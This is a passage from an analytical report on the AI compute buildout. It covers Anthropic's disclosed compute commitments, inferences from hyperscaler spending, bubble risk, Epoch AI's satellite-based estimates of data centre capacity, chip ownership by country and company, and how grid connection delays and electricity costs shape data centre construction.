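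Adding up every company's commitments would count some spending more than once, because many of them cover the same computers. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Google has to buy chips and electricity to provide that service, so some of the same computing will also appear in Alphabet's capital expenditure and purchase commitments. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon similarly relies on capacity that Amazon has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of these customers failed to pay, its supplier could be left with equipment it had bought to fulfil the contract.

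### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before its share sale in November 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The results were unaudited. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

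Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its revenue. In its November 2 filing, it put them at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later, it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

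| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $68 billion a year. That is slightly less than the company owes over the first twelve months, before any other expenses. If compute took up 60% of its revenue in the following period, Anthropic would need to bring in about $195 billion a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, likewise concludes that the company's annual revenue must reach the hundreds of billions.

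Not all of the $900.9 billion is fixed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total depended on conditions or came with rights to cancel. But some contracts require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports another $150–175 billion of likely compute payments outside the total. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that customers have made no equivalent promise to Anthropic and can leave at any time.

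Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic must order compute years before it knows how much it will sell. The company plans for a level of growth that it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. Its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That also gave it some protection, since the money would cover slightly more than the first year's commitments.

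### What the spending implies about expectations

Spending on this scale would bankrupt a company that got nothing back. Wachter and Wachter use this to estimate, from the five large companies' spending, how much more productive those companies think AI has become. They assume that the companies invest only where they expect at least to break even.

In the model, the output of the AI sector depends on its productivity, *z*, and its capital, *K*, which means its data centres and equipment:

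output = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Companies keep investing until the last dollar earns 40 cents a year, just enough to cover the 15% annual return investors require and the equipment's 25% annual loss of value. The last dollar's earnings depend on the ratio of productivity to capital, so if productivity rises 2.7-fold, companies should keep investing until their capital has also risen 2.7-fold.

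Wachter and Wachter then run this reasoning backwards, from the spending to the rise in productivity:

1. The companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, they owned four times as much, or $620 billion.
2. They are due to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027.
3. Suppose productivity rose by a factor of *g* just before 2024. The companies would replace $155 billion of old equipment, expand their capital from $620 billion to $620 billion × *g*, and then replace a quarter of the larger amount in each of the next three years.
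4. This gives 155 + 620(*g* − 1) + 3 × 155*g* = 2,452, so *g* is about 2.7.

The 15% return doesn't affect the answer, because it is the same before and after the jump. Once the companies have built all the extra capital, the AI sector's output is also 2.7 times as large, and American GDP is about 5% higher. That is a big effect compared with economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, based on the tasks AI can perform, that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points in ten years.

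Wachter and Wachter also describe much more speculative futures in which one or two more jumps raise GDP by 20% or 58%. They assume a 50% chance of another jump in each of two years because that represents the greatest possible uncertainty, not because of any evidence in the accounts.

Even the factor of 2.7 is only approximate. The 2027 estimate is uncertain and accounts for 44% of the spending. If the companies spent no more that year than in 2026, the factor would fall to 2.4. If half of the 2022 spending was unrelated to AI, and this non-AI spending stayed constant afterwards, the factor would rise to about 4.4, because the companies would have started with much less AI capital.

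### If companies are mistaken or afraid

The calculation shows what managers would have to believe, and Wachter and Wachter accept that managers can be wrong. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers soon needed. Someone applying the same method to the telecoms companies' spending would have inferred a jump in productivity that hadn't happened.

Companies can also overbuild because they are racing. If five companies each expect to win half of a market worth $1 trillion a year, together they would build enough to serve $2.5 trillion of demand, and most of them would be disappointed. Wachter and Wachter address this by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Each would need a large improvement to break even alone, by a factor ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, but the calculation doesn't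 show that all five could achieve this.

Fear of falling behind could also make the estimate too high. If Google thought rivals' AI might take $50 billion a year from its search business, it could sensibly spend a lot to prevent this, even if the new data centres added nothing to its present income. The model would count this defensive spending as a sign of higher productivity. Managers might also be too cautious, in which case the true factor would be higher. The factor of 2.7 is best understood as the improvement the companies need for their spending to pay off.

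The estimate is also about money, so the AI sector could become 2.7 times as productive by selling useful, ordinary software to many more businesses, without anyone coming close to AGI.

### AI's share of the American economy

Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five companies' spending will equal 2.4% of American GDP in 2026, up from 0.6% in 2022. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. But they acknowledge that their calculation compares the companies' worldwide spending with the output of one country.

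Epoch AI gets a lower share because it tries to count only investment inside the United States. It adds up spending on data centre construction, networking equipment, and computers beyond the 2015 to 2022 trend. For networking equipment, it assumes that about 70% goes to the United States. Applying the same proportion to the $755 billion would reduce Wachter and Wachter's 2.4% to about 1.7%. Epoch AI also leaves out Amazon's warehouses, which reduces the share further. Wachter and Wachter's figure is better for judging how much the companies are investing in total, and Epoch AI's for judging how much of that investment takes place in America.

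Neither share measures AI's contribution to economic growth. When an American company imports a $4 million server, the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP, because statisticians count the $4 million as investment and then subtract it as an import.

Subtracting imports makes a big difference to estimates of AI's contribution to growth, because manufacturers make most AI chips and assemble many servers abroad. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that technology investment added more than one percentage point to annualised American growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports. Over the first nine months of the year it accounted for about a fifth of growth. These findings undermine the popular claim that AI spending alone was keeping the American economy going. They have little bearing on the pace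 of AI development, since imported servers can train models just as well as American ones.

### Whether the boom is a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of an asset's price that its expected future income cannot justify. Suppose a share costs $100, of which $60 reflects expected profits and $40 is a bubble. If investors require a 10% return, the bubble part has to grow to $44 after a year and $48.40 after two, because it will never earn them any profits. It disappears once buyers stop expecting the price to rise.

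In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, Wang and Chen (2026) look for bubbles separately in each part of the industry. They find the best support for high prices among the large infrastructure companies. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. They are more worried about private model developers, speculative data centre projects and software firms with thin profits. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". This seems right, but the long contracts between developers and their suppliers could spread trouble from one part of the industry to the others.

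Rental prices provide some evidence that the data centres are worth building. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and power equipment. Cloud companies advertised similar racks for $6.6–10.1 million a year, and running one cost around $0.2 million a year. At those prices, a fully rented rack would pay for itself in less than a year. If its owner charged half the lowest advertised price and rented it out only 60% of the time, it would pay for itself in about two and a half years.

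That leaves some room for disappointment, though big customers usually pay less than the advertised price. How long the equipment stays useful also matters. Google spreads the cost of servers over six years in its accounts, while Wachter and Wachter assume four. A company that buys $100 billion of servers records a cost of $16.7 billion a year over six years, or $25 billion a year over four. If the servers last only four years, a company that assumed six will have overstated its early profits.

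Even if investors lose a great deal of money, their spending could still make AI arrive sooner, because the chips they paid for would have been running in the meantime. But a crash would probably slow AI down afterwards. The fibre that telecoms companies laid in the 1990s remained useful for decades, but if AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and nobody replaces it, only 42% will be left after three years.

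### What the accounts show about speed

Anthropic's $5.0 billion of spending on short-term compute is the clearest sign in these accounts that a company wants to move quickly. It equalled 29% of the quarter's revenue, and Anthropic could have paid less for similar capacity if it had been able to wait for a long-term contract. Jassy described a similar choice to Amazon's investors, saying that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years but that the opportunity wouldn't last that long.

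Companies were sometimes limited by things other than money. Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity, while its Azure cloud business grew by 48% in a year. In such a case, a bigger budget might only raise prices or move Microsoft ahead of another customer. Accounts can show that a company paid more to get compute sooner, but not how much later the whole industry would have had it without that spending.

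Company accounts also can't separate the pursuit of AGI from ordinary business. Anthropic may have rented its expensive extra compute to train better models or simply to keep up with customers, whose payments had risen by 47% since the previous quarter. National accounts do distinguish between these uses in principle. They treat a personal ChatGPT subscription as consumption and OpenAI's training of a new model on Amazon's cloud as investment in research, as Carpinelli and colleagues explain. But the same server could do both jobs in one day, so a company can build a data centre for its customers and later use the chips for research on more advanced AI without recording any new capital expenditure.

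## What satellite images and chip sales show has been built

Companies can announce large data centres they never finish, but anyone who buys satellite images can see which buildings have roofs and cooling equipment. Researchers can also use sales figures to estimate how many AI chips exist. These measurements show that companies have turned much of their spending into working computers, though usually a few months later than forecasters expected.

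### Measuring a data centre from above

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. Its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and recognise AI data centres by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. The cooling units are the most informative, because nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat that the operator has to remove.

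Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate a data centre's power capacity from images of its cooling equipment. They count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then divide the total by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. Unless they have better evidence, they multiply IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers or 1.4 for other companies to estimate the capacity of the whole site. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

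A published chip count gives a more reliable estimate. Each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 50,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip and its share of the server draw 1.8 kilowatts, together they need 90 megawatts, and other computing equipment adds 14%, for a total of about 103 megawatts. Each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the building has roughly 127,000 H100-equivalents. Most sites have no published count, so the researchers estimate the number of chips from the power the computing equipment draws, and infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

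Epoch AI says that about 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 1,000 megawatts, the true value should usually be between roughly 700 and 1,400. The errors may be slightly larger than this, because the researchers adjusted their cooling model to fit some of the data they tested it on. But the method did well at Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. A SpaceX securities filing later put the first group of chips there at 210 megawatts.

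The researchers have also made bigger mistakes. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, about four times their present figure. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. One of the two largest AI sites in the world, at New Carlisle, Indiana, consists of such buildings, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on permits, roof completion dates and a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running there.

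In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By early December it covered 99 sites and an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It had only 13 sites in November 2025, but much of the growth since then comes from better searching, so the total is a poor guide to how fast companies are building.

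### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first on November 6, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and Stargate Abilene with about 824. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which moved it into first place. The table uses the later figures, from Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

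| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

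Power is an imperfect guide to compute. Abilene has less power than New Carlisle but more compute, because its Nvidia chips perform about 57% more operations per megawatt than the Amazon Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle. The 57% figure compares peak rates from specification sheets, and the difference in practice could be larger or smaller.

The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin. It has 369 megawatts now and should reach 2,263 in the second quarter of 2028, with about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Epoch AI also projects 1,925 megawatts at New Carlisle, 1,750 at a Stargate site in New Mexico and 1,632 at Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, all in 2028. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, which may be why SB Energy's 10-gigawatt project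 at Portsmouth is missing from its ranking.

Plans can change even after construction starts. Microsoft replaced its original design for part of the Wisconsin site with a new nine-building plan. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have brought the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts, and that Microsoft took over the extra 900 megawatts. A developer's withdrawal, like its announcement, can therefore have little effect on how much gets built.

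### Forecasts and construction times

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total power, including cooling. The next table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates, converted from IT power to total power where necessary.

| Site | Land clearing began | First building in use | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached 1 GW | Time from clearing to 1 GW |
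|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 16 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 | March 2026 (borderline) | Not in current plans | – |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | September 2025 | May 2026 | Projected for 2027 | About 5 years |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 months |

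None of the five projects met its date. Three were two to four months late, a modest delay for projects of this size. Prometheus will be at least eight months late. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* treats 636 megawatts of IT power as that site's full planned size, which implies total power of roughly 760 to 890 megawatts.

SpaceX was the fastest builder, partly because it started with an existing building. It also put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get quicker approval. Meta's Prometheus site looks very slow because the company began clearing land before ChatGPT existed and has kept adding to the site, using weatherproof tents as well as ordinary buildings.

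*OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the market-data firm Cleanview, supports two of these findings. Cleanview did its own satellite analysis and also found that New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March 2026. It reports that Abilene's first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, faster than any others it had measured, but the next two ran late.

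Epoch AI has also sometimes counted data centre capacity as running before it was. A building can look finished from above well before its chips are running. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings at Abilene were in use. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, which matched only two buildings, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had reached a record 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for that month. Infrared drone video from August showed heat coming from the roof vents of only four of a group of six tents.

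When it has no other evidence, Epoch AI calculates construction times by assuming that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. This is reasonable, but it could hide an improvement in how quickly companies install chips. Epoch AI used this rule to date the latest two buildings at New Carlisle, adding four months because some equipment was unfinished.

The starting dates are more certain. All five sites were under construction before Trump's permitting order of July 2025, and four of them before Biden's order that January. Neither order can have caused companies to start these sites, although Trump's might have helped with later stages. State tax exemptions are older and could have played a part. Any effect of the federal orders on new construction should show up at later sites, such as the five Stargate projects where work began between the third quarter of 2025 and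 early 2026. Apart from a small one in Ohio, none of these projects had working capacity in April 2026.

### Whether growth has sped up

Researchers estimate the world's total AI compute by counting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines manufacturers' accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable because the company has disclosed some of its shipments. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s.

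In *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that total compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling about every seven months. This growth rate is higher than the 2.5-fold annual growth in quarterly sales since 2024 because the longer period includes the 2023 boom.

The total computing power of AI chips sold is now growing more slowly than its long-run average. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies that manufacturers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers shipped about 13 million that year. That would have raised the total from 7 million to 20 million, or 2.9-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total's growth will gradually slow to the same rate.

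Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The revision to Prometheus hardly affects this trend, because other sites set similar records at about the same time. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Compute has grown faster than power because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

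These rates look faster than the earlier trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months and their power needs about every year. But the paper fitted its trend to every system that was among the world's ten most powerful when it opened, including government machines, while Epoch AI follows only the record holder. The performance of leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, doubling about every eight and a half months. The paper also measured performance in 16-bit rather than 8-bit operations, though this probably matters little because most chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones.

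Extending the older trend gives a rough comparison of the two. In February 2025 the largest site was Colossus 1, SpaceX's earlier data centre in Memphis, with 200,000 H100-equivalents. If that record had grown 2.7-fold a year, the largest site would have had about 1.2 million by the end of November 2026. Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million, 25% more. An estimate for a single site could easily be off by that much.

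Future sites also look close to the old trend. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system would need 9 gigawatts in June 2030 if its power kept doubling every year. The same trend implies 2.25 gigawatts in June 2028, almost the same as the IT power projected for Fairwater Wisconsin that spring. If that site sets the next major record for compute, the doubling time from Colossus 2 will be about eleven months.

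The largest sites have therefore probably grown a little faster since 2024, but the difference is small enough that changes in measurement could explain it. A company could still start a larger site in early 2027 and finish it before Fairwater Wisconsin is finished, since Colossus 2 took only 16 months to reach a gigawatt.

### Who owns the chips and where they are

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* reports that Google alone has about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPU chips.

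Most of the large sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. This pattern partly reflects where the researchers have looked, although they use a lower size threshold abroad to make the list more balanced. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 and China had 15%, but their data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

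China's share appears smaller in its own figures. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations a second) in June 2025. An H100 performs about one million billion 16-bit operations a second, so that is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. The world total was probably around 11 million at the time, which would give China about 7%. The Chinese count may not include every company's chips, and the true share could well be between the two estimates.

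Satellite images show one Chinese site in some detail, Huawei's data centre at Horinger. It is in Inner Mongolia, one of the regions where the Chinese government planned its computing hubs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. The researchers could tell that some cooling fans were turning because the blades left coloured streaks in the images. At another point they saw condensed water vapour above the towers.

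In early November, Epoch AI put Horinger's compute at 7% of Colossus 2's, but the later estimate for Colossus 2 reduces that to 5.5%. Chip quality accounts for much of the gap, since Abilene gets about 2.6 times as much compute from each megawatt as Horinger does. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, but by then the largest American sites may have several million. Horinger is currently smaller than Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, which Epoch AI estimated in June had about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

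The gap could widen if China has to depend on its own chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 22 times as much computing power as Huawei. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two, Nvidia's output would be about 100 times what Huawei could make with Chinese memory.

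That comparison exaggerates the gap between the compute available to American and Chinese developers, because Chinese developers also have foreign chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Nvidia and AMD chips designed for the Chinese market but leaves out smuggled ones. Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad. All the evidence still points to a large American lead, and American companies are adding far more compute than China is.

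### What the computers are doing

A site's capacity is the most power it can use, and Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60–80% of that because of idle time and maintenance. Chips can also wait weeks or months between delivery and first use. This delay may help explain why two estimates of OpenAI's share of world compute differ. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 9% of the 20 million sold by then. But Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of operational compute at 10–15%, which implies that only 12–17 million were running. Chips shipped in the last quarter could account for most of the difference.

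Even chips that are running may not be training new models. Google and Meta use a lot of compute to recommend content and target ads. A site's purpose can also change. xAI built SpaceX's two Colossus sites, but its competitor Anthropic now uses both. The compute exists, but it would be wrong to attribute all of it to xAI's pursuit of AGI.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers had available at the end of 2025. Its central estimates are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for xAI. Together, these make up about 30% of all the AI chips sold by then. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because their parent companies don't say how they divide their chips between AI research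 and other work.

OpenAI's computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, much faster than the world total. The company split that year's compute roughly evenly between serving users and research (including training), after giving research a larger share in 2024. If research received two thirds in 2024, its compute grew from about 260,000 to 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.4-fold, despite its smaller share in 2025.

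## Whether electricity limits the buildout and policy relieves it

Energy policy can speed up AI only where a lack of power is delaying data centres. Waits for a grid connection are long in several of the places where companies most want to build. But companies can often get power another way or build somewhere else, and they are also short of memory chips and turbines.

### The wait for a grid connection

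A data centre often has to wait for grid power because the local network needs new lines or substations first. Companies can build very large data centres in one to two years, while new transmission lines in rich countries take four to eight, according to Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*. Connections in Europe's established data centre hubs can take up to ten years. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) put the wait in Northern Virginia at five to seven years.

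Worldwide, over 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in grid connection queues, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. The queues exaggerate the demand for power, because companies will never build some of the projects and developers tend to ask for bigger connections than they need at first. Serious projects still have to wait in the same queues.

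### Gas turbines, batteries and other ways around the grid

Many American developers plan to power data centres with gas burned on site. Kauf (2026), in the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI*, counts 47 GW of such projects for US data centres, including those only proposed. About a fifth of the projects had begun clearing land or building, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 GW of data centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

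Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in just 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, then spiked in nearby parts of Memphis.

Few companies will be able to repeat this on a large scale, because turbines are scarce. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the wait for a new turbine at five to seven years. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA estimates that such a site must install 30–70% more capacity than it uses, so a 1-gigawatt data centre needs 1.3–1.7 GW of turbines. On-site generation therefore worsens the turbine shortage for everyone else, and the agency doubts that it is a faster route for the industry as a whole.

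The load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, which can disturb the local grid. Batteries smooth out these swings. They can also power a site through brief shortages, but most run down after a few hours. According to the IEA, data centres could have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030.

### What a month of delay costs

Companies put up with these complications because electricity is a small part of what an AI data centre costs. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $0.53 billion at $60 each. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that such a site costs about $29 billion to build and equip, or $5.8 billion a year when spread over five years, roughly the life of the servers.

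Epoch AI has since published a more detailed model of an American site with 1 GW of IT power. It includes financing costs and is based on buildings lasting longer than servers. The total cost is $8.5 billion a year, and the model's assumptions imply that about $0.59 billion of this is for electricity. The total rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

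A third estimate comes from Foxconn, which makes AI servers. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a capital cost of up to $47 billion per gigawatt with newer Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is close to this, at $44 billion, if the gigawatt covers only the servers.

| Estimate for 1 GW | Electricity per year | Other costs per year | Ratio |
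|---|---|---|---|
| $29 billion over five years, power at $60 per megawatt-hour | $0.53 billion | $5.8 billion | 11 |
| Epoch AI's current model | $0.59 billion | $7.9 billion | 13 |
| Foxconn, newer chips | $1.3 billion | About $7.8 billion (hardware only) | 6 |

In the first example, each month the finished site stands idle wastes about $480 million worth of its equipment's life. Halving the price of electricity would save $263 million a year, about as much as opening 16 days sooner would.

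Suppose the grid can supply the site in 18 months at $60 per megawatt-hour, while an on-site plant can supply it in 12 months at $120. The on-site power costs an extra $2.6 billion over five years, but waiting six more months for the grid wastes $2.9 billion of equipment, so the on-site plant is the better deal. Governments that want data centres sooner should therefore expect more from quicker connections than from cheaper electricity.

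The calculation assumes that the servers are already in the building. A company that sees the delay coming can lose much less by ordering them later or installing them elsewhere. The industry also loses little computing if the chips go to another site.

### Off-grid power across the United States

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for 4,317 locations in the continental United States. It models a site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a peak load of about 131 megawatts. The site can use the grid, its own gas plant with diesel backup, or its own solar panels and batteries. The off-grid systems must meet the site's full needs at least 99% of the time.

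The researchers simulate each system hour by hour, using local weather, cooling needs and gas prices. They then calculate a cost of electricity that includes the value of the computing the company loses while it waits:

speed-adjusted cost = (cost of building and running the system + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The calculation discounts later years at 7%. It values each lost chip-hour at $2.40, the price of renting an H100, so losing the whole site for a month costs about $175 million.

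If speed didn't matter, the grid would usually be the cheapest source of power. At a site in the Permian Basin of West Texas, solar panels and batteries would supply power at $270 per megawatt-hour, even in the study's most efficient design. That design delivers direct current, which chips use anyway, so it needs no inverters to convert it to alternating current. It is on average 18% cheaper than the usual design.

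Solar compares much better with grid power when the cost of lost computing time is included. The Permian site would draw roughly 100 megawatts on average. Solar would cost it $184 million a year more than grid power at $60 per megawatt-hour, an extra cost with a present value of about $2.1 billion over 25 years. A year without the chips also costs about $2.1 billion. The two options therefore cost roughly the same if the grid connection takes one year longer than solar, and solar is much cheaper if it takes three years longer.

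| | Solar and batteries | On-site gas | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until power is available | 2 years | 4 years | 2.5–5 years, depending on the state |
| Share of locations where it is cheapest | 85% | Almost none | 15% |
| Share if gas takes only 3 years | 56% | 35% | 9% |

Grid power is still the better choice in East Texas and Georgia, where companies wait about three years for it and industrial power costs less than $60 per megawatt-hour. In the typical location, it would become the better choice only if the value of a chip-hour fell to $1.61.

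The finding that speed matters more than the price of power is more convincing than the ranking of technologies. Newkirk and colleagues estimated grid waits from the queues for power plants, but the waits for data centres may be longer or shorter. They also leave out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes grid power look cheaper than it is. On the other hand, some of the direct-current equipment is not yet on the market, and they assume that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres for panels without delay. They also count every chip as idle until the power arrives, which overstates the loss for a company that has other sites.

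Companies that need power quickly have mostly chosen gas. Renting turbines or using spare ones is much faster than ordering a new plant, but Newkirk and colleagues expect the supply of these turbines to run out.

### Data centres that can wait

A data centre needs fewer new power lines if it can use less electricity when the grid is busiest. Wu and colleagues tested how much this might help by adding three data centres to a standard model of a transmission network with 118 connection points. Their program finds the largest data centres that the network can support in all 8,760 hours of a year without overloading a line. The data centres can postpone some jobs and send some users' requests to another site, but they have to finish all the work.

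| Flexibility | Data centre capacity | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,635 MW | – |
| Moving requests between sites | 4,884 MW | 5% |
| Postponing jobs | 5,621 MW | 21% |
| Both | 6,232 MW | 34% |

The two kinds of flexibility add 362 megawatts more together than separately. A site can postpone work until the local lines are free, and if they stay busy, it can send other work elsewhere.

A gain of a third without any new lines is large, but a real grid might gain less. The program plans the whole year using demand figures for every hour, which a real grid would not have in advance, and the result depends on how much of the work can be delayed.

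Ostrovsky cites a much larger figure for the entire American grid, which could take 76 GW of new load if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, with the cuts made at the busiest times. Losing 0.25% of a year's computing would cost the 1-gigawatt site in Epoch AI's model about $21 million, while opening a month earlier would be worth more than 30 times as much. Ostrovsky points out that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it. The difficulty is partly technical, but data-centre operators also have little reason to offer flexibility unless they get a faster connection in return. The American grid operators' latest proposals to the federal regulator, FERC, could make that exchange possible. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the projects now in connection queues.

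### Places with different rules

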